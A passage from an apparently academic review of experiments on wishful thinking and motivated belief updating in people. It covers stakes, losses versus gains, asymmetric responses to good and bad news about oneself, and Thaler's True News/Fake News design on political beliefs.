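In this model, s is how strongly a person feels anxiety, q is the chance that the threatened harm occurs, Z is how bad the harm is, M is the bonus and λ is the strain.

The bonus had no significant overall effect on wishful thinking in any of the first four experiments. In experiment 2, the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. Participants noticed the difference in bonus, since they took longer and reported concentrating harder when it was high. In the high-bonus trials, wishful thinking about threatening patterns cost them an expected £0.87, or about ten minutes' pay on the recruitment website.

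A very large λ could explain why the bonus made no difference, but Z should still have an effect, because the formula makes wishful thinking proportional to Z whatever the value of λ. When Engelmann and colleagues increased the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This test is less decisive than it looks, because the larger loss may not have felt close to 50 times worse. Participants risked a fifth of their starting money in both cases, and their average anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale.

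The same result fits poorly with Mayraz's theory, in which the bias also grows with the stake. In his own test, halving the value of the profits roughly halved the gap, but too few students took part to rule out chance. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a certain point and not at all beyond it. That point would depend on how clear the evidence is, not on the size of the bonus or the loss.

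A bonus can still reduce wishful thinking if it leads people to get better evidence. The dots in experiment 4 stayed on screen for up to 40 seconds, so participants could count them. Among those who said they sometimes counted, the higher bonus significantly reduced wishful thinking. People who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking at either bonus. Those who said they never counted were right 73% of the time, and the higher bonus did not significantly change their wishful thinking. Participants chose whether to count, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

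Engelmann and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found no benefit from paying for accuracy. Simmons and Massey (2012) offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions, but the fans remained too optimistic about their team. Lench and Ditto (2008) found that payments had no effect on people's optimism about bad events in their own lives. Neither study shows that the optimism was motivated, since the fans were not assigned a team at random and may hear more good news about their own. But both are consistent with the results of the experiments with assigned stakes.

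Payments did shrink the partisan gaps in surveys about politics, probably because some partisans were giving answers they didn't believe out of loyalty to their party. Participants have no such loyalty to a left-tilted patch. Together, the experiments with assigned stakes favour theories in which desire shifts beliefs without people weighing the consequences of being wrong. They don't show what happens when an error could lose someone their savings or their health, because no accuracy bonus in them was above €20.

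### Losses and gains

Most economic experiments on wishful thinking have offered people something to win, and their results are mixed. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Barron found no sign of it in a later experiment on financial news. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that people deceive themselves mainly to escape anxiety, so they used their fifth experiment to compare losses with gains.

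In one experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time one of two patterns appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8. As intended, the loss group felt more anxious and the gain group more excited. The loss group was about 14 points more accurate on the pleasant pattern than on the unpleasant one. The gain group was about 5 points less accurate on the pleasant pattern, which looks like pessimism.

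Engelmann and colleagues think hedging may explain the reversal, because the reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. Similarly, Huseynov and colleagues found that farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic, while more cautious participants were pessimistic. But the two versions of the fifth experiment offered the same sums, so anyone who had carefully worked out how to hedge would have hedged in both. If hedging is the explanation, people must think of it more easily when the sums are described as gains than when they are described as losses.

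Even so, wishful thinking does not seem to be limited to losses. Mayraz's students could only gain, since the worst possible wheat price left them with their fee and no profit, but they were still biased towards the outcome they wanted.

### Choosing between two explanations

The results may also be mixed because stakes affect some people strongly and others hardly at all. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested this with 193 students at Purdue University, using evidence that had two possible explanations.

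The students saw two carts, each holding an urn marked X and an urn marked Y. In one problem, 70% of the balls in cart A's urn X were purple, as were 25% of those in its urn Y. In cart B, the shares were 35% in urn X and 85% in urn Y. A computer chose one of the four urns at random, drew a ball and showed its colour, and the students stated the probability that it had come from an urn marked X. A purple ball makes X more likely than Y if it came from cart A (a 74% chance of X), but less likely if it came from cart B (29%).

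Purple balls are more common in cart B, so cart B fits the evidence slightly better. Under Bayes' rule, it gets slightly more weight, and the probability of X is 49%. Some people instead settle on the cart that fits better and ignore the other, so they answer 29%. If a wish for X is strong enough to make them prefer cart A, their answer jumps to 74%. For someone who averages over both carts, the same wish shifts the weights only a little.

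Each student answered 27 questions in which X and Y paid the same and 27 in which X paid about 13 cents more. Qiao used the first set to sort the students into types. The extra payment for X raised the average stated probability of X by 1.7 percentage points. The increase was 0.5 points, and not statistically significant, among the 132 students who seemed to average the two explanations, and 8.4 points among the 33 who seemed to adopt the best-fitting one. Of the seven students who were close to the best-fit answers in the problem described above, six jumped to answers near those implied by the other cart when X paid more.

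Hedging would have pushed these answers away from X, so it can't explain the increase. But the 8.4 points may be too high because of how Qiao sorted the students. In seven of the nine problems, the best-fitting cart points away from X more than the other one does. Students who gave low answers in the first set partly by chance were therefore more likely to end up in the best-fit group, and their answers would tend to rise in the other set whatever X paid. With 27 answers per student, chance probably didn't decide many of the classifications. Still, a version of the sorting that allowed some types to make larger random errors put 63 students in the best-fit group and reduced the effect there to 4.9 points. The overall increase of 1.7 points doesn't depend on the sorting.

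## Comparing how people learn about themselves and about neutral facts

Experimenters can randomly assign who profits from a high wheat price, but not who wants to be intelligent. Studies of ego-relevant beliefs, which bear on a person's view of their own ability or character, therefore compare how people respond to good and bad news about themselves with how they respond to news about something they have no reason to care about, such as a roll of dice. People who respond more strongly to good news than to equally reliable bad news, or the reverse, are updating asymmetrically. If they do this only when the news is about themselves, a motive is a plausible cause.

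### The standard experiment

Many of these studies follow the design in *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, 2022), which circulated as a working paper for years before it was published. People take an intelligence test and state the probability that they scored in the top half. They then receive a hint about whether they did from one of two equally likely characters. Wise Bob always tells the truth and Joke Bob answers at random, so the hint is right 75% of the time. People state their probability again, and the process repeats.

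Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, ran a large version with 297 students at Aarhus University. Each student took three five-minute tests, on visual patterns, anagrams and numbers, and competed in each against seven others. After each test, the computer drew six balls from an urn of ten. If the student was in the top half of the group, seven of the urn's balls were black and three were red. If not, the numbers were reversed. A black ball was therefore good news that was right 70% of the time. Students stated the probability that they were in the top half before the first ball and after every ball, which gave 18 updates per person, and the researchers paid them for accuracy using the matching method.

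The experimenter sets how reliable the news is, and so can calculate each person's Bayesian benchmark from the probability that person stated before the news. The neutral control repeats the procedure with a question about something other than the participant. Möbius and colleagues asked some participants to come back and judge a robot's performance. Other researchers have used another participant's score, dice, or balls in an urn.

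### Giving good and bad news separate weights

To analyse the answers, researchers take Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form and attach a weight to each part. If the news is right with probability r, then:

after good news: log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + G × log(r / (1 − r))

after bad news: log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds − B × log(r / (1 − r))

A regression on all the updates estimates the three weights. For a Bayesian, δ, G and B all equal 1. Base-rate neglect makes δ smaller than 1, and conservatism makes both G and B smaller than 1. Updating is asymmetric if G and B differ.

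Suppose the news is right two times in three, so log(r / (1 − r)) is about 0.69. A woman starts at 50%, where the log prior odds are zero. Bayes' rule takes her to 67% after good news and 33% after bad news. If she weights good news by 0.9 and bad news by 0.5, she moves to about 65% after good news and 41% after bad news. One piece of good news followed by one piece of bad news should return her to 50%, but with these weights she ends at 57%.

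The regression can also correct for base-rate neglect, which made the student in the earlier example look like a pessimist when she started at 70%. Suppose a man also starts at 70% and gives both kinds of news full weight, but gives his prior a weight of only 0.6.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 82% | 54% |
| Prior weighted at 0.6 | 77% | 45% |

If the researcher forced δ to equal 1, the formula would give a G of about 0.5 and a B of about 1.5, as if the participant gave more weight to bad news. A regression that estimates δ finds the correct values, which are 0.6 for δ and 1 for both G and B. But it can only account for errors it has a term for, which is why the neutral control matters.

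### What the studies found

Möbius and colleagues found that people gave substantially more weight to good news about their ability than to bad news, and that they updated too little overall. Both biases were much weaker in the robot task. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied beliefs about intelligence and beauty. People who got good news stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule, while those who got bad news responded erratically and paid too little attention to how strong it was. In a neutral task, the direction of the news made no difference. Barron notes in *Belief updating* that the asymmetry appeared in judgments of beauty but not of IQ.

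Ertac (2011), in *Does self-relevance affect information processing?*, found instead that people gave too much weight to bad news about their performance and became too pessimistic, except when they started out very confident. Their errors in a neutral version of the task were smaller and went in no consistent direction.

Buser and colleagues first estimated that students gave good news a weight of 0.36 and bad news a weight of 0.25. But about 10% of all updates went in the wrong direction, for example upwards after a red ball. When the researchers left out every test in which a student had made such a mistake, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.404 and 0.398.

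Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, asked 326 students at New York University about four events. Two were whether they had scored in the top 15% on a quiz of mathematics and English, and whether they had correctly guessed the temperature on a past day. For the quiz, 95 of the students judged another student's score instead of their own. The other two events were dice rolls with a probability of about 11%. After stating a probability, each student received three hints about whether the event had happened, each correct two times in three.

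| Question | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Own quiz score | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Another student's quiz score | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Own guess of the temperature | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Roll of two dice | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Roll of four dice | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The asymmetry was even larger for the dice roll, where students had no reason to dread a particular result, than for events about themselves. This weakens the suggestion from the first two rows that people are biased towards bad news about themselves and fair about others. Coutts also gave each student a 50% chance, separately for each event, of a stake that paid $80 if the event happened. The weights were 0.59 and 0.78 for events in which students had money or pride at stake, and 0.58 and 0.81 for events in which they had neither.

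In several studies, women responded less than men to both good and bad news, which could reflect lower confidence in their own ability. Coutts found the same difference on neutral questions, where neither ability nor money was at stake, so confidence is probably not the reason.

Barron studied only beliefs about money, with 222 participants in London and Berlin. The computer picked one of two urns, and participants knew the probability of each, which ranged from one in six to five in six. One urn had five blue balls and three red, and the other had three blue and five red. Participants saw five draws and after each one stated how likely the computer was to have picked the mostly blue urn. In one group, both urns paid £0.10. In the other two groups, the mostly blue urn paid £10, so a blue ball was good news.

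This design allows a test that doesn't depend on the regression. Suppose one person gives the blue urn a one-in-six chance and then sees a blue ball, while another gives the red urn a one-in-six chance and then sees a red ball. The two have equally strong evidence for their respective urns. If wishes don't matter, they should then give those urns the same probability, whether or not they know Bayes' rule. Barron made 45 comparisons of this kind, within and between groups, and none was significant at the 5% level. On average, participants were close to the Bayesian benchmark. Most individuals also responded about equally to the two colours, so the average wasn't the result of large, equal groups of optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out.

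Participants could collect both the £10 and an accuracy bonus, so they might have hedged. Some saw a table that added the two payments together, and they gave lower probabilities to the urn they hoped for than people who saw only the bonus. But the table lowered their answers before and after a draw by similar amounts, so it had little effect on the estimated response to news. Barron also measured how each person reported probabilities they already knew, used this to correct their answers, and reached the same conclusion.

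Among the economic studies available at the time, Barron lists three that found a stronger response to good news, three that found a stronger response to bad news, and five, including his own, that found no asymmetry due to preferences. This count is open to dispute, because Barron puts an experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele among the five, while Buser and colleagues, who include van der Weele, report that the experiment showed a tendency to overweight bad news.

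### Why the results differ

One reason is how researchers treat updates in the wrong direction, which they usually drop as signs of confusion or inattention. In the experiment by Buser and colleagues, such mistakes were about twice as common after bad news as after good news. Random slips would be equally common after both, and the researchers suspect that self-serving motives caused some of the mistakes. If so, dropping them removes some of the bias that the experiment is meant to measure. Dropping them also removed more than half of the updates. But the students had no neutral task, so nobody knows whether they would have made the same mistakes about a stranger's score. Möbius and colleagues still found their asymmetry after excluding people who made such mistakes.

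Students in Coutts's experiment also gave too little weight to whichever kind of hint they received less often. Those who got one "yes" and two "no" hints gave "yes" a weight of 0.43 and "no" a weight of 0.83, while those who got two "yes" hints and one "no" gave "yes" 0.80 and "no" 0.56. Most of the events were unlikely, and 63% of all hints were "no", so this habit made the group look pessimistic. In the published version of the paper (2018), Coutts describes it as a new variation of confirmation bias.

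Coutts suggests that differences in the mix of good and bad news might explain why other studies got conflicting results. That could help explain Ertac's result, although her hints worked differently and sometimes settled the question. It does less to explain the optimism in the other two early studies, where good and bad news were about equally common, so a preference for the more common kind of hint should roughly cancel out.

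Good news also goes mostly to people who did well, and they may respond to all news differently from people who did badly. Suppose half of a group are high scorers who give every hint a weight of 0.8, and the other half are low scorers who give every hint 0.4. If hints are right 75% of the time, three-quarters of the good news goes to the high scorers and three-quarters of the bad news to the low scorers. The average weight is then 0.7 on good news and 0.5 on bad news, even though each person weights both equally. Barron avoided this problem by using urns, which reveal nothing about the participant. In Coutts's experiment, better scorers responded more strongly to "yes" hints, but not to "no" hints. Möbius and colleagues found no significant link between test ability and either bias, which makes this a less likely explanation for their result.

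People tend to be more confident about their own score than about somebody else's, so they start the personal and neutral tasks with different priors. Möbius and colleagues dealt with this by giving the robot the same chance of success that each person had claimed for themselves. But in the robot task, people start from a number they were told instead of a vague impression of how the test went, and this may change how they update. A better control would keep the question the same and change only how much the answer matters. Drobner and Goerg did this, and people updated more optimistically when the test seemed more important.

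Buser and colleagues found some related evidence by comparing the same student across three tests. Students were initially more confident about skills they considered important for their field of study. They also responded less to news about those skills, although this effect was significant only at the 10% level, and their responses to good and bad news were no more asymmetric. Ignoring both kinds of news is one way to protect a high opinion of oneself. But the initial confidence may not come from motivated beliefs, because people often choose a field they expect to be good at.

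Asymmetry also varied within individuals, with correlations between tests ranging from −0.04 to 0.15. A student who was unusually conservative on one test, however, tended to be so on the others, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37. Wishful thinking was more consistent than asymmetry in the experiments with electric shocks and lost money, but the two measurements there came from the same task.

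Barron considers several other explanations, but the number of possible answers, whether people form their own priors, and the size of the stakes don't separate the studies that found optimism from those that didn't. The clearest pattern is that experiments with only money at stake have generally found no extra response to good news, though results for beliefs about oneself still conflict. This pattern also fits the finding that wishful thinking is strongest when evidence is hard to read, since an urn with known contents leaves little room for interpretation.

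Another limitation of the standard design is that it measures beliefs within minutes of the news. People might give a bad result its full weight at first and forget it over the following weeks.

### News about cancer and car theft

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about how people update their beliefs about their own future. In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported that people changed their estimates of their personal risks more when the news was good than when it was bad. Many later studies in psychology found the same pattern. In 2016, Shah and colleagues argued that flaws in the method could produce it.

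In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017) defended the original interpretation with an improved version of the experiment. They asked 27 people about 80 unpleasant events, such as cancer or car theft. For each event, participants estimated the average person's risk and then their own. They then saw a figure for the actual average and estimated their own risk again. The news counted as good if the figure was lower than their estimate of the average and bad if it was higher.

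Researchers need to ask participants to estimate the average person's risk as well as their own. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of burglary is 30% but puts her own at 10% because she lives on the top floor. When she learns that the average is only 20%, she should lower her own estimate. A researcher who compared the 20% with her own 10% would classify it as bad news and conclude that she was wrong to lower her estimate. Because many people consider themselves safer than average, this misclassification would make a group seem to resist bad news.

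A second problem is that good and bad surprises of the same size should change beliefs by different amounts. Suppose a smoker puts the average risk of a disease at 20% and his own at 40%. His own odds are 2.67 times the average odds, and if that ratio is right, he should apply it to any new average. If the true average turns out to be 10%, his own risk should fall by 17 points, to 23%. If it is 30%, his risk should rise by only 13 points, to 53%. So he responds more to good news even though he is following Bayes' rule.

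Kuzmanovic and Rigoux therefore used a formula from Shah and colleagues to calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each person and event. They also made up the "actual" averages so that they could decide at random which events would bring good news. Participants lowered their estimates of their own risk by 7.5 percentage points on average after good news and raised them by 6.5 points after bad news. Their estimates also differed more from the Bayesian answer after bad news.

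The difference is only about one point, and the random assignment did not make the two sets of events quite equal. Before the news, participants estimated their own risk at 41.8% on average for events that would bring good news and 37.9% for the others. All of the events were unpleasant, so good news always called for a lower estimate. Someone who found it easier to revise any number down than up would look like an optimist.

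A model based on Bayes' rule also fitted the answers less well than a simpler learning model, in which people responded to the gap between the average they expected and the average they saw. The response was stronger after good news. But if people don't follow Bayes' rule here, their distance from the Bayesian answer is weak evidence of a motive. An accuracy bonus can't encourage careful answers either, because nobody can check a person's lifetime risk of cancer at the end of a session.

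In 2017, Garrett and Sharot replied directly to Shah and colleagues' 2016 critique, maintaining that the optimism survived the proposed corrections. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), three of whom had co-written the critique, then tried the method on events that people had no reason to welcome or fear. *Optimism where there is none* reports three preregistered studies with a total of 300 people. Updating seemed biased for these neutral events too, which a motive can't explain. The results also varied between samples and between methods of analysis in ways that the researchers could not interpret.

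Some of the asymmetry for cancer and car theft may still come from a wish to be safe. To measure that part, a researcher would have to subtract the asymmetry that appears when people don't care about the answer, as in Coutts's comparison with dice. The instability that Burton and colleagues found makes this difficult, because an estimate of the artificial asymmetry from one group may not apply to another.

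## Keeping the question fixed and changing how much the answer matters

Asking people about dice or a robot instead of themselves changes their motive, but it also changes other things, such as their starting beliefs. In three more recent experiments, all participants therefore answer questions about their own score on the same test, and the researchers randomly vary how much comfort a flattering answer can give.

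### Changing how important a test seems

Drobner and Goerg gave 419 people in Munich 15 picture puzzles like those in IQ tests. Participants first stated the probability that they had scored in the top half of their session. They then read one of two articles, which presented evidence either that IQ predicts income and health or that IQ tests are a poor measure of intelligence. Next, they received two hints about their result, each correct two times in three, and restated the probability after each one. They could win €2 under the matching method, and they knew that they would not learn the true answer.

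Because the articles came after the first answers, the two groups started from similar beliefs. Base-rate neglect, or any other error that depends on those starting beliefs, should therefore affect both groups about equally.

Readers of the favourable article rated the test as more important for success in study and work, as intended. Their final beliefs were also 4.8 percentage points more optimistic, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The weights on good and bad news, for which a Bayesian would score 1, differed as well:

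| | Favourable article | Critical article |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on good news | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Weight on bad news | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Difference | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Bad news also made readers of the favourable article more likely to ignore a hint or to change their beliefs in the wrong direction, but it had no such effect on readers of the critical article. This supports Buser and colleagues' suspicion that motives cause some apparent mistakes, and that excluding them hides part of the bias. When Drobner and Goerg excluded everyone who had changed their beliefs in the wrong direction or had never changed them, readers of the favourable article still gave good news more weight than bad news, but the difference between the two groups was no longer significant (p = 0.16).

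The main doubt is whether the articles changed only the motive. Suppose a student has always had good grades. If IQ tests predict academic success, her grades are evidence that she did well on the puzzles, and she should raise her estimate before she receives any hint. If the tests measure very little, her grades don't indicate how she scored. So she could end up more optimistic after the favourable article even if she had no desire to be clever.

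Drobner and Goerg reasoned that a general shift of this kind would raise final beliefs by similar amounts whatever hints people had received. The favourable article raised them by 8.1 points among people with two good hints, 3.7 points among people with two bad ones and 0.6 points among people with one of each. But the gap between the first figure and the other two could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The simple formula in which people trade comfort against accuracy also predicts the same shift after any hints, so uneven shifts are as much evidence against that formula as against an honest inference.

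Nobody stated a belief between reading the article and getting the first hint, so any effect of the article alone looks like a stronger response to a good first hint and a weaker response to a bad one. If the articles moved the two groups' estimates just three points apart, say to 53% and 50%, that would explain the whole difference in asymmetry after the first hint. The second hint is a cleaner test, because people's starting belief by then includes the effect of the article. The difference after the second hint was in the same direction but smaller and not significant (p = 0.34). The experiment is good evidence that people become more optimistic about a test when it seems important, but weaker evidence that they do so by weighting news unequally.

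The favourable article also gave people a practical reason to want an accurate answer, since IQ would matter more for choices such as a career. That reason should have brought their responses to both good and bad news closer to Bayes' rule, but only their responses to good news moved closer.

### Deciding that the test was unimportant

At the end of the session, participants rated how important the test was and how hard they had tried. Those with unlucky hints played down both. Among people with the same score, each additional bad hint lowered the odds of a higher rating by about a quarter, for both importance and effort.

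Playing down the test could be an honest inference, since someone with good reason to think herself intelligent can treat a poor result as evidence that the test is bad. Drobner and Goerg think the effort ratings are harder to explain this way because the hints came after the work. But people who weren't sure how hard they had tried might reasonably guess their effort from the result.

If people play down a test's importance for motivated reasons, motivated beliefs are harder to measure. A person who has decided that a test is meaningless no longer needs to believe that they did well on it. Drobner and Goerg found that playing down was concentrated among people whose final beliefs were more pessimistic than Bayes' rule implied, and almost absent among the rest. A researcher who recorded only beliefs about the score would count the pessimistic group as free of self-serving bias. Drobner and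 Goerg recommend making it harder for participants to dismiss the test after bad news.

### News that people receive and news that they imagine

In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, Kozakiewicz (2024) kept the importance of the test the same and varied whether the news was real or imagined. The idea is that pride and disappointment come from what a person believes now. Imagining a bad result doesn't change that belief, so the person has nothing to defend against.

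In Bonn, 428 people took an IQ test and stated how likely they were to fall into each of ten ranks, with rank 1 for the top tenth. The computer then chose one of two boxes with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Box 1 held balls numbered 1 to 10, and Box 2 held ten balls that all showed the participant's own rank. Participants stated the probability that the ball had come from Box 2, and so how likely the number was to be based on their own test result.

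Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that her rank is 2, and the ball shows a 2. Box 1 has a 10% chance of producing a 2, and by her estimate Box 2 has a 30% chance. The ball is three times as likely to have come from Box 2, so she should answer 75%. The instructions explained this calculation to everyone.

Of the participants, 322 saw one real ball. Before the draw, the other 106 stated what they would believe if the number were one, two, and so on for each of the ten numbers. Their answer for the number the computer later drew counted for payment.

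After adjustment for the Bayesian answer, people who really received a 1, 2 or 3 rated Box 2 as 9.9 percentage points more likely than did people who really received a worse number. For imagined numbers, the difference was −0.3 points. Kozakiewicz estimates the effect of good news being real at 10.1 points, with a standard error of 4.6. Almost all of the bias was in response to good news, since people found real bad numbers about as convincing as imagined ones. The effect was nearly the same among people whose number came from Box 1 and was therefore random, so differences in ability don't explain it.

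People may not think as carefully about imagined news, because each imagined answer had only a small chance of counting for payment, sometimes as little as 5%. However, imagined answers followed the Bayesian benchmark about as closely as real ones and were no more scattered. General carelessness would also affect good and bad numbers alike, so it could not easily produce the 10-point effect. Imagining all ten numbers might also help people understand the task, so Kozakiewicz made the other group look at every possible number for at least 15 seconds each before they saw their ball.

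However, someone who judges ten numbers in a row may notice that she is judging a 2 more leniently than a 9 and correct herself, while someone who judges only one number has nothing to compare it with. Kozakiewicz found similar results using only the first five imagined answers, which makes this explanation less likely, although five answers still allow some comparison.

A bigger limitation is that the main estimate excludes about 40% of the people who saw a real ball. They had given the rank on their ball a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update on an event considered impossible. Adding back those whose number was only one rank outside the range they had thought possible made little difference. The pattern reversed among the remaining 89, who were more sceptical of surprisingly good numbers when the numbers were real. Kozakiewicz suggests that this news seemed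 too good to be true. Across everyone, the unadjusted extra credence for real good news was 5.8 points. The 10-point effect therefore applies to flattering news that people already found plausible.

### Expecting to learn the truth

Kozakiewicz's participants could look up their results only a week later, and Drobner and Goerg's participants never learned theirs. An optimistic belief may give little comfort to somebody who is about to see it contradicted. *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (Drobner 2020, published in a journal in 2022) tested this idea in an experiment with 200 students in Munich.

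After an IQ quiz, the students stated their chances of coming first, second, third and last in a group of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they would see their true rank at the end of the session, and told the other half that they would not. Each student then learned whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and stated their chances again.

Drobner calculated how far each student's expected rank should have moved under Bayes' rule, then estimated the ratio of the actual change to the predicted one, which would be 1 for a Bayesian.

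| Expected to see their rank? | News | All 200 students | Without 87 who made a logical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Good | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| No | Bad | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Yes | Good | 0.53 | 1.11 |
| Yes | Bad | 0.65 | 1.05 |

Students who did not expect to see their rank followed Bayes' rule much more closely after good news than after bad news (p = 0.004). Those who expected to see it showed no significant difference.

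These scores measure whether people distinguish strong news from weak news, which isn't quite the same as optimism. Students who got bad news and did not expect to see their rank still lowered their expectations, but by roughly a third of a rank regardless of how strong the news was. On average, students who did not expect to see their rank finished with beliefs that were not significantly more optimistic than Bayes' rule implied. The difference between the two halves of the experiment is also less certain than the result within one of them. The gap between good and bad news was 0.59 in one half and −0.12 in the other, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference.

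The last column of the table comes from an independent reanalysis by Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, which reproduced all of Drobner's results and found no coding errors. Adjusting for age, gender and field of study changed little. But the news ruled out last place for students who learned they had beaten someone in their group, and first place for those who learned they had lost to someone, and 87 of the 200 students still gave the impossible rank some probability. Excluding these 87 reduced the gap between good and bad news from 0.59 to 0.30 among students who did not expect to see their rank, and the gap was no longer significant. Batmanov and Grigoryeva attribute part of the lost significance to the smaller sample and don't regard the original result as refuted.

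Some of these errors may be motivated, in which case excluding the students who made them hides part of the bias. Among students who did not expect to see their rank, 25 of the 50 with bad news still gave themselves a chance of being first, while 16 of the 50 with good news still gave themselves a chance of being last. Among those who expected to see it, both numbers were 23. Wishful errors would produce this pattern, although the gap between 25 and 16 could be due to chance.

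People might also think harder if they expect to see their rank and find out how wrong they were, and careful thought would remove honest mistakes as well as motivated ones. The error counts do not suggest this, since 46 of the 100 students who expected to see their rank made the logical error, compared with 41 of the others. People who expect to see their rank may also lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. The balanced responses in that half of the experiment could then result from opposing motives towards comfort and caution.

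Drobner also found that students rated the test as less important after bad news, but only when they did not expect to see their rank. Among those students, good news roughly tripled the odds of a higher importance rating. An honest inference about the test's quality should have appeared in both groups. However, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in the reanalysis.

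Whether participants expect to learn the truth might help explain why earlier studies disagree. Drobner lists 15 psychological studies of future events such as illness, which no experimenter can resolve by the end of a session, and 14 of them found optimistic updating. Of eight economic studies, only the one by Coutts explicitly told participants that they would learn the truth, and it found pessimistic updating. But the other seven gave participants no clear information about whether they would, and the psychological studies differ from the economic ones in many other ways, including the disputed methods for measuring bias.

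If expecting to learn the truth really does prevent motivated beliefs, people must take into account how long a comfortable belief can last. This fits theories such as Optimal Expectations better than those of Mayraz and Thaler, in which desire shifts beliefs regardless of the consequences. But the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues suggest otherwise, because participants leaned towards the harmless pattern even when an electric shock could prove them wrong within eight seconds. However, a few seconds of relief may matter more to someone awaiting a shock than to someone awaiting a test result.

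## Asking people to judge the source of news that carries no information

News about a test score should change what people believe about themselves, so researchers have to work out how much of that change is justified. Thaler avoids this problem by using news that gives people no honest reason to change their minds about its source.

### The procedure, and why a Bayesian learns nothing

In June 2018, Thaler asked about 1,000 Americans online questions such as how many murders and manslaughters there were per million Americans in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The question gave the 2008 figure, from before he took office, as 54. The correct answer was 53. Republicans presumably prefer a high number and Democrats a low one. Each question had three steps.

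1. The participant gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. This is the median of their belief.
2. The computer picked one of two sources at random. "True News" always tells the truth and "Fake News" always lies. The source reported that the answer was either greater or less than the participant's number.
3. The participant stated the probability that the message came from True News, in steps of 10%.

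Better answers in the first and third steps raised the chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose a woman answers 50 and then reads that the true figure is greater. True News would send that message only if the figure is above 50, which she considers 50% likely. Fake News would send it only if the figure is below 50, which she also considers 50% likely. In log odds, where the prior odds are the odds she gave True News before reading the message:

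log odds of True News after "greater" = log prior odds + log(chance above 50 / chance below 50)

The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so she has no reason to change her mind about the source. After "less", the ratio is inverted, which still gives 1. If she initially gave True News a 50% chance, she should answer 50% whichever message she reads.

The errors that complicate other experiments do not make a participant's answer differ between good and bad news here. Conservatism has no effect, even if its strength differs between good and bad news, because it misweights a log likelihood ratio that is zero. Base-rate neglect and a bias towards confirming the prior do change her answer, but equally after both messages. Someone who begins at 60% for True News ends at about 55% after either message if she gives that prior half its due weight, and at about 65% if she gives it one and a half times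 its due weight. Confirmation bias about the murder rate has no effect either, because neither message fits her existing belief better than the other.

Only the motive term in Thaler's version of Bayes' rule depends on the message:

log odds of True News = log prior odds + susceptibility × motive

The motive here is how much more a participant would like the message to be true than false. The added term is this motive multiplied by her susceptibility to it. The term is positive after a welcome message and negative after an unwelcome one, so if she trusts the source more after welcome messages, that suggests a motive. The experiment measures only the product, so it can't distinguish a strong wish from high susceptibility.

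### The results on politics

Nine of the topics were political, including refugees and crime, climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination in hiring. On average, participants thought that messages favouring their own party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. It grew with partisanship, from about 4 points for people who rated the two parties almost equally to about 14 for those who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest.

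If trust is centred on 50%, a 9-point gap means that trust is 54.5% after a welcome message and 45.5% after an unwelcome one. In log odds, these are log(0.545 / 0.455), or about 0.18, and about −0.18, a gap of 0.36. The wish therefore has the same effect as an extra hint that is right 54.5% of the time. A hint that is right two times in three shifts the log odds by 0.69. Thaler's direct estimate of the gap in log odds was 0.45, larger than 0.36 because many people gave answers far from 50%, where each percentage point corresponds to a larger change in log odds.

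Participants also answered three neutral questions, about the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States and a random number. They trusted messages about these 3.7 points less than welcome political messages and 4.8 points more than unwelcome ones. People therefore seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little.

Participants showed the bias even though they knew from the start that they would see every correct answer before they left. This result counts against the suggestion from Drobner's experiment that expecting to learn the truth is enough to prevent motivated beliefs.

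A year later, Thaler ran a preregistered replication with 1,050 new participants. The gap was 7.1 points on political questions with the original wording but 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. Some original topics, such as crime under Obama and girls' grades in mathematics, no longer produced a significant gap on their own. The bias is real, but its size depends a good deal on the choice of questions.

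### Pleasant facts

People might distort their beliefs about politics because doing so makes them feel better, or because it supports their identity and helps them to argue. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) separated these explanations by using the same procedure for facts that are pleasant or unpleasant but have little to do with the participant. One question asked what percentage of children with acute myeloid leukaemia survive for at least five years. Others were about infant mortality, global poverty, deaths in armed conflict and other people's happiness. In two experiments with more than 1,500 people, the gap between trust in good news and trust in bad news was almost exactly zero.

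| Subject of the message | Extra trust in the welcome message | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, 2018 experiment | 9.1 points | 0.6 |
| Politics, replication, original wording | 7.1 points | 1.2 |
| Politics, replication, other questions | 3.5 points | 1.0 |
| Pleasant facts | −0.2 points | 0.7 |
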